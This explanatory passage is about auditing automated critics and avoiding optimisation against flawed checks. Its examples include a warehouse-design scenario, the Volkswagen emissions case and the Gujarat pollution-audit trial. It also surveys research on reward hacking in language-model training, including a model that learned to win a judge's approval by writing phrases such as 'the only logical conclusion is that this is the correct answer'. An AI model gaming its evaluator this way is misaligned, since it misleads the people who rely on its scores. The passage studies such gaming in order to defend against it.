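For years, official emissions tests put cars on rollers in a laboratory and followed a published sequence of speeds. In a notice of violation issued in September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software to recognise the test. According to the agency, the software used signals such as steering-wheel position, speed and air pressure, and switched on the full emission controls only when these matched the test procedure. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

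Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. Testing more cars in the same laboratory, even cars chosen at random, would not have exposed it.

The European Union has required on-road tests for new car models since September 2017 and for all new cars since September 2019. Its public rules define the permitted temperatures and the mix of town, country and motorway driving, but traffic and weather vary from trip to trip. Manufacturers therefore know the range of conditions but not the exact test.

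Testing on the road made the measurements less precise. The EU at first allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, then reduced this allowance but kept a margin for errors in the portable instruments. A car that is clean only within the permitted temperatures can still pass the on-road test, and any check drawn at random from a published range has the same weakness.

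For the warehouse, the nearest equivalent is an unannounced drill in the finished building on a January morning. Rerunning the simulator with new random numbers is more like testing another car on the same rollers, because the simulator itself hasn't changed.

### Panels of critics and shared errors

The best-studied way to avoid depending on one critic is to use several at once. Early experiments by Coste and colleagues found that averaging several reward models, which are critics trained on human preferences, often reduced the harm from optimising too hard. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) also found that combining reward models helped, especially when they were pre-trained separately (pre-training is the first and longest stage of learning). Some exploits still worked because all the models made similar errors.

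Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how much a panel is worth. If *J* equally accurate critics have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

*J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)ρ)

independent critics. With a correlation of 0.3, ten critics are worth 2.7 independent ones and a hundred are worth 3.3. The three cost estimators that shared half their error variance were worth only 1.5.

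If the company draws one critic at random for each round of training, the generator is still optimising the panel's average score over many rounds, and any error that all the critics share is still present in every round. Drawing one critic takes fewer resources than running the whole panel every time, but each score is noisier.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that the critics' scores can't reveal a shared error, such as every cost estimator leaving out the roof. Finding it requires information from outside the panel.

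In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) show how much a little outside information can help. They trained a language model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it when a judge model rated the answer correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The language model had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

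Averaging the verdicts of four different judge models made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse, because the model being trained found phrasing that most of the judges accepted. Giving a judge the correct answers to 10% of the problems kept accuracy stable. Giving it the answers to just 1% still prevented the collapse, though accuracy fell slightly. This suggests that a company with three similar simulators would do better to have fire engineers evaluate a few layouts than to buy a fourth simulator.

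### Dropping criteria at random during training

There are few direct tests of random or rotating critics. *AgentTune* (2026), a system for training AI agents, picks the judge's instructions at random on every call so that a model can't adapt to one fixed wording. This is a sensible precaution, but its use in a training system isn't evidence that it works.

The clearest experiment comes from Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained language models to answer medical and scientific questions, using a judge model that scored each answer against a list of criteria. At each training step, they left out a random share of the criteria. A stronger judge, which cost 20 times as much to run, graded the models on separate questions every 20 steps. The results for the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, were as follows:

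| Criteria left out | Medical: best score | Medical: average for steps 400–600 | Science: best score | Science: average for steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Leaving out criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. By step 600, the score on the science questions had fallen 21.5 points from its peak when the judge used every criterion, and 16.4 points when it used about half. Leaving out 60% of the medical criteria gave a slightly worse average late in the run than leaving out none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that makes an answer good. Each condition was run only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

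Stopping on time would have helped more than dropout did. Without dropout, the science score peaked at 67.5% near step 200, well above the final score of either dropout run. A company that can run an occasional full evaluation should first use it to find the stopping point. Dropping checks is mainly useful when the company can't tell where that point is.

Yang and colleagues show why the benefit is limited. On average, dropping criteria at random scales every answer's relative advantage by the same factor, which their training method removes. A coin toss doesn't affect a risk-neutral worker for the same reason. Random dropping does change the noise, however. Suppose one answer is 4 points ahead because of a single criterion, and another is 4 points ahead because of four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both leads average 2 points, but the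 first has a standard deviation of 2 points and the second only 1. Training may therefore be slower to pick up a trick that satisfies one criterion than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this only as an intuition.

The warehouse company could copy two details of their method. They score all 16 answers to a question on the same criteria, since otherwise an answer could win by getting an easier draw. They also tested dropping similar criteria together, which improved the results for every model size and both subjects. If two checks both measure exit width and each is dropped independently with a 50% chance, both are absent only 25% of the time, so a trick that satisfies them earns a reward the other 75%.

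*RubricArmor* (2026) points out that random selection doesn't repair flawed checks, and argues for fixing them before training. Using a better judge also helps. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a judge that agreed with a reference panel on 76% to 82% of verdicts with one that agreed on 92%. Models exploited the better judge less but never stopped exploiting it.

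### Critics that learn alongside the generator

Some researchers update the critic during training so it can learn to recognise new tricks. *Cooper* (2025) describes training a language model and its reward model together, and reports better results than with either a fixed reward model or fixed rules alone. The method also combines rule-based and learned rewards and uses another language model to help update the critic. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this extra information rather than from the updating.

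In Rentschler and Roberts' experiment, updating the judge made little difference by itself. Accuracy was similar whether the judge changed along with the model it was judging or was a frozen copy of the original. The judge that changed was also the one whose reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed.

Training a generator and its judge together can create new problems. *V₁* (2026) describes a single model that learns both to write programs and to judge them. The model could earn a high reward as a judge by writing obviously wrong programs and correctly rejecting them. To prevent this, the researchers trained it as a judge only on pairs that contained at least one correct program. They needed reliable tests to identify the correct programs.

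Another approach keeps the judge fixed and adds an opponent that improves. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) has two copies of the same model argue before a weaker judge, and both learn from the result. This reduced reward hacking, measured by how much the judge's accuracy declined during training. For the warehouse, a second model could earn points for reporting a blocked exit that the first had overlooked. However, two copies of one model may both miss that the roller door stays shut.

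### Replacing a critic

A new check may correct the old one's errors but introduce its own. Suppose simulator A treats shut doors as open, and simulator B ignores blocked aisles. If the company trains the generator against A for a year and then against B, the generator may stop relying on shut doors and start blocking aisles. Alternating between the simulators every round reduces the reward for exploiting either error. At the end, the company should run the winning design through both simulators, even if one has been retired.

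Scores from the old and new simulators aren't directly comparable. Wan and colleagues describe a robot-training method that rescores stored experience whenever its reward model changes. The company should likewise run its leading layouts through the new simulator before comparing them with new ones. Otherwise, an old layout may stay in first place only because the old simulator gave better scores.

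The company should also repeat its tests on each new simulator, using layouts that weren't used to tune the simulator and every false pass the company has found so far. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, researchers tuned a judge on 15 software projects until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 projects, it agreed only 52% of the time.

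## Auditing critics against full evaluation

The researchers discovered the drop from 80% to 52% only because they had human labels for all 54 projects. The warehouse company has no labels for a new simulator until it pays for them. In an audit, it fully evaluates a chosen sample of designs to measure how far it can trust a critic. Each evaluation may take the fire engineers weeks, so the choice of sample matters a great deal.

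### Random designs or champions

Suppose the company draws 300 designs at random, evaluates them fully and finds that the critics judged none of them too favourably. As with planted faults, this puts the rate of such errors below about 1%, with 95% confidence. But the company will build the champion of a pool of perhaps 1,000 designs, and a favourable error is often what makes a design win. Ma and Zhao prove that an error which affects a share *p* of random designs can affect a share of champions as large as

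1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*,

where *N* is the size of the pool. When *Np* is small, this is almost *N* times *p*. With *p* at 1% and pools of 1,000 it is practically 100%, so the 300 clean audits don't rule out that every champion is flawed.

Auditing champions avoids this problem. For each audit, the company draws a fresh pool of 1,000 designs, has the critics pick the champion and evaluates it. If at least 5% of champions are flawed, the chance of *n* clean audits in a row is at most 0.95^*n*, which falls below 5% at *n* = 59. To show with random designs that fewer than 5% of champions are flawed, the company would have to show that *p* is below 0.05/1,000, or 0.005%, which takes about 60,000 clean audits.

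One failure in 93 champion audits, or two in 124, still supports the same 5% limit. But the company has to set the number of audits beforehand, because auditing until the figures look good would be another form of selection.

Random audits can also make a safe critic look unsafe. One of Ma and Zhao's surrogates was too optimistic about 4.8% of random options but none of its champions. A random audit would have rejected this surrogate, because certifying a failure rate of 1% in pools of 100 would have required an error rate of at most 0.01% on random options.

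Each champion audit has to repeat the real process. If the generator normally revises every layout twenty times, the search behind each audit must do the same, because a shorter search would produce champions with different flaws.

Clean audits show that champions are about as good as the critics' estimates, but not that they are the best designs in their pools, because nobody has evaluated the other 999. To test whether they are, Ma and Zhao fully evaluate a champion and one fresh random design, and count a failure if the fresh one is better by more than a set tolerance. Any of the *N* designs in a pool could be the overlooked one, so the failure rate per comparison has to be *N* times smaller than the rate the company will accept. For pools of 100, a 10% limit and 95% confidence, that means about 3,000 comparisons without a failure, or 6,000 full evaluations. Ma and Zhao prove that, in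 the worst case, no other audit could give this guarantee with far fewer evaluations.

In the simulations, guaranteeing the champion design's own value took only about 250 evaluations. This less demanding guarantee will usually be enough, because a warehouse that costs what the estimate stated is acceptable even if the pool contained a slightly cheaper one.

### Predictions may propose but not certify

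Ma and Zhao also give a rule for using a critic's predictions safely. The company may use predictions to choose which designs to try next, and a surrogate may even train on its own output. But the company must base any conclusion it relies on, such as which design is better, when to stop or what price to report, only on full evaluations.

They use an example with two candidates to show what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose a surrogate predicts that warehouse A will cost 9 million euros and B 10 million, but the true costs are the other way round. If the company records each prediction as a contractor's bid, 1,000 predictions look like 1,000 bids in close agreement. The statistical margin of error shrinks almost to zero, and the company certifies A, the more expensive warehouse, without a bid from any contractor.

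If the company bases its conclusions only on real bids, they are correct with the stated confidence however bad the surrogate is. A poor surrogate still wastes money, because the company sends the wrong designs to the contractors. In Ma and Zhao's experiments, search guided by a good surrogate found an option of the target quality after 94 evaluations, compared with 204 for random search. Search guided by a deliberately biased surrogate did worse than random search for most of the budget, but the reported results stayed valid because they came from evaluations.

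The rule still lets the company use some predictions as evidence, provided it has calibrated them against full evaluations of selected designs. Certifying that a design is close to the best can also still take many evaluations. On one task with 1,152 options, a search without a certificate used 340 evaluations. Certifying that the gap between the chosen option and the best was at most 5% of the range took 480,555 noisy evaluations on average.

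### How much an audited critic saves

Ma and Zhao also used the 432 surrogate fits described earlier to test the audit that compares a champion with a fresh design. With many rounds, the audit's failure rate had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 with the value lost by trusting the surrogate. With 120 rounds, a more realistic number, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.94, still higher than those for R² on any of the tasks. Ma and Zhao acknowledge that this is partly expected, since the audit imitates the selection whose results it predicts. The finding is still useful because a fairly small audit can predict the loss when R², the standard accuracy measure, often can't.

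They then measured the saving on the neural-network designs. Finding a design in the top 1% by random draws takes 100 full evaluations on average. With an audited surrogate choosing champions from pools of 100, about one champion in four was that good, so each success took about four evaluations. This is the 25-fold saving they report. It leaves out the 200 evaluations that trained the surrogate and the 120 that audited it. With those included, the saving depends on how many good designs the company wants:

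| Good designs wanted | Evaluations per design, everything included | Saving over random draws |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84 | 1.2-fold |
| 25 | 17 | 6-fold |
| 100 | 7 | 14-fold |
| 1,000 | 4 | 23-fold |

Random draws are a weak baseline, and a search that learned from its own evaluations would narrow the gap. The company also saves nothing if it has to certify the best of a fixed list of unrelated designs, because it then has to evaluate every one.

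A company that wants a single warehouse is below the break-even point, so it should skip auditing its critics and spend the money on evaluating the finalists, as it did with the contractors' bids.

### When an audit expires

An audit applies to one trained critic and one source of designs. Two surrogates trained by the same procedure can behave in opposite ways, as the linear pair described earlier did, so an audit done before retraining doesn't cover the retrained critic.

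Ma and Zhao audited surrogates that predict how well small neural networks classify one set of images, then used them to choose networks for two other sets. After a new audit of 120 evaluations for each change, all 24 guarantees about the chosen networks' quality held. When they also shifted a known share of the candidates towards weak designs, a 3% shift was enough in theory to void the original guarantee, but in practice the guarantees held until the shift reached about 20%. The company can't rely on that margin because it can't observe how far its generator has drifted. It should repeat the audit whenever it retrains the generator or a critic, or moves to a new kind of site.

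Failed audits show where a surrogate needs correcting. In one simulation, Ma and Zhao corrected wrong predictions starting with the highest-ranked candidates, and the surrogate met the standard again after 50 to 530 corrections. Correcting candidates at random hadn't fixed any of the tested cases after 6,400 corrections. In initial training on a hard simulated problem, however, evaluating only the designs that already looked best took three times as much data as sampling evenly, because the surrogate learned too little about the rest.

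### Steering training with audits

Verdicts alone can't show a generator which of its passing designs to give up. Audits can, and Moya and colleagues built a training method around them, which they call projected audit correction. Each round works as follows:

1. The generator produces some designs, and the check passes or fails each one. From the verdicts, the training program works out the change to the generator's parameters that raises the pass rate fastest.
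2. The supervisor audits a random sample of the passing designs. If the sample is one in four, each false pass in it counts four times, to stand in for those that nobody audited.
3. From these false passes, the program works out the change that would make false passes more likely, and reverses it.
4. It removes any part of the reversed change that would alter the pass rate. This is the projection.
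5. It adds the remainder to the ordinary training step.

A generator with only two parameters shows why the projection helps. One parameter sets how many exits a layout has, and the other sets what share of them are roller doors. The simulator treats every door as open, so more exits raise the pass rate, while more roller doors leave it unchanged and turn sound layouts into false passes. Suppose that one unit of the first parameter adds half a point each of sound layouts and false passes, and one unit of the second moves 0.3 points from sound to false. With a correction strength of 10, one training step has these effects:

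| Training step | Pass rate (points) | False passes | Sound passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Correction without projection | −4.0 | −2.9 | −1.1 |
| Projected correction | +1.0 | −0.4 | +1.4 |

Without projection, the correction removes exits as well as roller doors, because both contribute to false passes. The projected version changes only the share of roller doors.

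The method works only if the correction is strong enough. Let *g* be the direction that raises the pass rate fastest, *h* the direction that raises false passes fastest, and *h*⊥ the part of *h* that leaves the pass rate unchanged. False passes then decline and sound ones increase when

λ|*h*⊥|² > *h*·*g*,

where λ is the strength of the correction. The right-hand side is the rate at which ordinary training adds false passes. In the example, λ × 0.3² has to exceed 0.5, so any strength above about 5.6 will do. If every change that reduces false passes also lowers the pass rate, *h*⊥ is zero and no strength is enough.

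The proof also assumes that the audits cover all the false passes the generator produces. A random sample can stand in for full coverage on average if every passing design has some chance of being audited. A small sample may still give a misleading result in any one round.

Moya and colleagues first tried this on contextual bandits, small problems where a generator picks one of a fixed set of answers to each prompt. With a small neural network as the generator, the projected correction reduced false passes and increased correct answers. The unprojected correction at first reduced both false passes and correct answers. When the audits covered only a small part of the false passes, many remained at the end.

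They then returned to the digit-replacement task, where a language model can pass by copying a mostly wrong hint. These are averages over five runs of 20 rounds:

| Training | Passing | Correct | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before these rounds | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Verdicts only | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction, all passes audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
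| Unprojected correction, all audited | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Unprojected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

Auditing a quarter of the passes took 72 audits per run instead of 293, with little loss. Projection produced results sooner here but made no lasting difference. When all passes were audited, 85% of answers were correct after five rounds with projection, compared with 66% without it. A supervisor who can tolerate a temporary drop in the pass rate could start with the simpler version, without projection.

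The audits in this experiment were exact and free because a program supplied every answer. Seventy-two fire-safety studies would cost far more than most searches are worth, so for buildings the method is practical only with a cheaper reference, such as a very detailed simulation. The company would also need new audits after training on the old ones, because that training changes the generator.

### The Gujarat trial

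If the team that runs the generator also chooses and pays the auditors, it has a reason to prefer lenient ones. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had been required to hire and pay an outside auditor for a yearly report. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings.

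The trial covered 473 factories over two years. Duflo and colleagues picked about half of them at random for a new system:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
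- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the better half 52,500.

Towards the end, the colleges also rechecked some factories under the old system without warning the auditors, which allowed a direct comparison:

| Readings | Old system | New system |
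|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust just under the limit, according to rechecks | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

"Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. False passes fell by about 80%. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the factories in the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

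The factories also reduced their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which face the harshest penalties when the regulator has evidence against them.

The trial tested the whole package, so it can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Rechecks would have little effect if a reputation for leniency still brought in business, and an auditor paid a higher fee could still take a bribe. Non-randomised evidence from the trial suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year.

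### What carries over to artificial critics

Rechecking 20% of a simulator's verdicts measures its errors but won't reduce them, because a simulator isn't paid a fee it could lose. Randomly assigning one of ten copies of the same model also changes nothing, because all ten have the same weaknesses.

The trial is more relevant to the people who choose the critics. A team that can pick among three simulators will tend to choose the one that passes its designs, much as factories could shop for an auditor. Someone outside the team should choose the simulator and control the budget. The budget matters particularly for AI judges, because a judge with too little computing time to read a whole layout can still return a verdict, which is worth about as much as an audit whose fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring.

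Critics that learn are closer to the human case. If a company trains a judge on whether the design team was satisfied, the judge will become lenient. Training it to agree with full evaluations is the closest equivalent to the second-year bonus. The company should choose the sample of designs for full evaluation after the judge has given its verdicts, so the judge can't treat the sampled designs differently. Most of the sample should be champions, because only champions get built, whereas in Gujarat every factory was already running.

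Layouts that evacuate in 179 simulated seconds, just under the limit, can be tested by comparing the simulated times with the fire engineers' times. In Gujarat, the auditors' readings crowded just under the limit but the rechecks did not, which is how Duflo and colleagues could tell that auditors were inventing numbers. If the engineers' times are also close to 179, the generator has only removed spare margin. If they range up to 260, the generator has found errors in the simulator.

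### How often to audit

The right share of champions to audit depends on how many flawed ones the company can tolerate. If it audits a random share *a* of its champions, and full evaluation always detects the flaw, the average number of flawed champions that get through before an audit catches one is

(1 − *a*)/*a*.

| Share of champions audited | Flawed champions missed before one is caught |
|---|---|
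| 100% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 5% | 19 |

The failure rate doesn't appear in the formula because it affects only how long the company waits to catch the first failure. At Gujarat's 20%, the company would build four noisy warehouses for each one it caught in time. That ratio may be acceptable for noise, but it would not be for buildings that trap people in a fire, so every champion needs the evacuation study.

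The company can also set the audit rate by comparing costs. If a study costs 40,000 euros and would prevent a mistake worth 2 million, it pays for itself whenever more than 2% of champions are flawed. Even 59 clean audits can't rule out a flaw rate of 3% or 4%, so the company should keep studying every champion until it has far more evidence.

When the company calculates the failure rate, it should leave out any audit prompted by a suspicious jump in the scores, because such audits find more flaws than a random sample would.

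### When the full evaluation is disputed

The calculations so far assume that full evaluation is always right. The disputed crystals mentioned earlier show how hard that can be to establish. They came from the A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Berkeley where robots mix and heat powders, and software analyses the X-ray pattern of the product to decide whether the attempt succeeded. In 2023, its developers reported that it had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days, and two more with human help.

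Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through the published results one by one. Of the 36 compounds that the developers classed as full successes, they found at least one fault in 35:

| Fault | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| The proposed structure fits the X-ray pattern very badly | 18 |
| The analysis used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
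| Nothing shows the predicted ordering of the atoms, and a version without it was already known | 24 |
| The identification is right, but the compound was already known | 3 |

They concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. Five of the compounds, for example, were close relatives of Naples yellow, a family of pigments that goes back to ancient Egypt.

Most of these faults arose because the analysis tested whether the predicted compound could explain the X-ray pattern, but not whether known compounds explained it equally well. In some cases, X-rays can't distinguish between the possible compounds. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally, so the pattern hardly changes when the two swap places. Repeating the measurement wouldn't help, so someone would have to use a different method.

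Gerbrand Ceder, one of the developers, wrote in a reply quoted by Chemistry World that a human could analyse the samples to a higher standard, but that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve. In a later *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) explained that "new" meant new to the prediction system and not necessarily to science. They had also re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and reviewers checked the work. The re-analysis confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes, and they removed the other four from the total as inconclusive. They removed another compound from the discussion because it had been in the training data by mistake.

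The correction makes the case less clear-cut than Ma and Zhao's account suggests. The claim of dozens of discoveries has not held up, but researchers still dispute whether the laboratory made what it set out to make. The two sides may partly disagree about what counts as success. If a sample has the right elements in the right proportions but some atoms in random positions, one side could count it as a success while the other considers it a known material. Leeman and colleagues also had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, which reduced the quality of the data.

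The warehouse company can avoid a dispute like this by writing down what counts as a pass before the audit and keeping the raw measurements. Evaluators should also look for the most likely innocent-looking reason a poor layout could get a good result. If everyone leaves the building in 150 seconds during a drill, the layout may be sound, or the staff may have known about the drill and waited near the exits.

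### Correcting for errors in the truth

If the company knows roughly how often its full evaluation is wrong, it can allow for those errors. For example, if the fire engineers miss one unsafe layout in five, they will flag only 4% of champions when 5% are unsafe, so the company needs 74 clean audits instead of 59 to support the 5% limit. If the engineers also reject 2% of safe layouts, even perfect critics would fail at least one of 59 audits about 70% of the time, so a second team should review every failure before the company blames the simulator.

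Comparing two teams' findings can also give an estimate of how many unsafe layouts both missed. Suppose the teams independently review the same 100 champions. One finds eight unsafe layouts and the other finds six, with four in common. The second team found half of the first team's eight, so it probably found about half of all the unsafe layouts, which puts the total at about 12. Together the teams found ten, so both missed about two. If both teams rely on the same handbook, they will tend to miss the same layouts, and the true number will be higher.

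Random measurement error is easier to deal with. Ma and Zhao show that the company needs no extra audits when evaluations are noisy, as when bids vary between contractors, but it has to promise somewhat less about each champion, by an amount that grows with the noise. Systematic errors are worse, and the proof behind Moya and colleagues' correction doesn't cover them. If the engineers also assumed that the roller door opens, their audits would steer the generator towards designs with that door.

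### When nobody can evaluate the design in time

Some results, such as the warehouse's noise level and final bill, arrive only after the company has chosen a design. The company can still learn from them if it saved the critics' verdicts when it made the choice. Every finished building was a champion, so each final bill provides a champion audit of the cost estimator at no extra cost. But a company that finishes ten warehouses a year would need six years to collect 59 final bills, and it will probably have changed the estimator by then.

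It can also open the building in stages. An unannounced drill in January, with 60 people inside instead of 240, would reveal the shut roller door while the remaining exits still have enough capacity for everyone.

No stage is long enough to test a property such as how the floors will hold up over 40 years. The company can test beams and joints separately, or restrict the generator to floor types that have already lasted that long elsewhere. If it does neither, the rule on proposing and certifying still applies, and the company can report only that the design passed its checks, not a failure rate.
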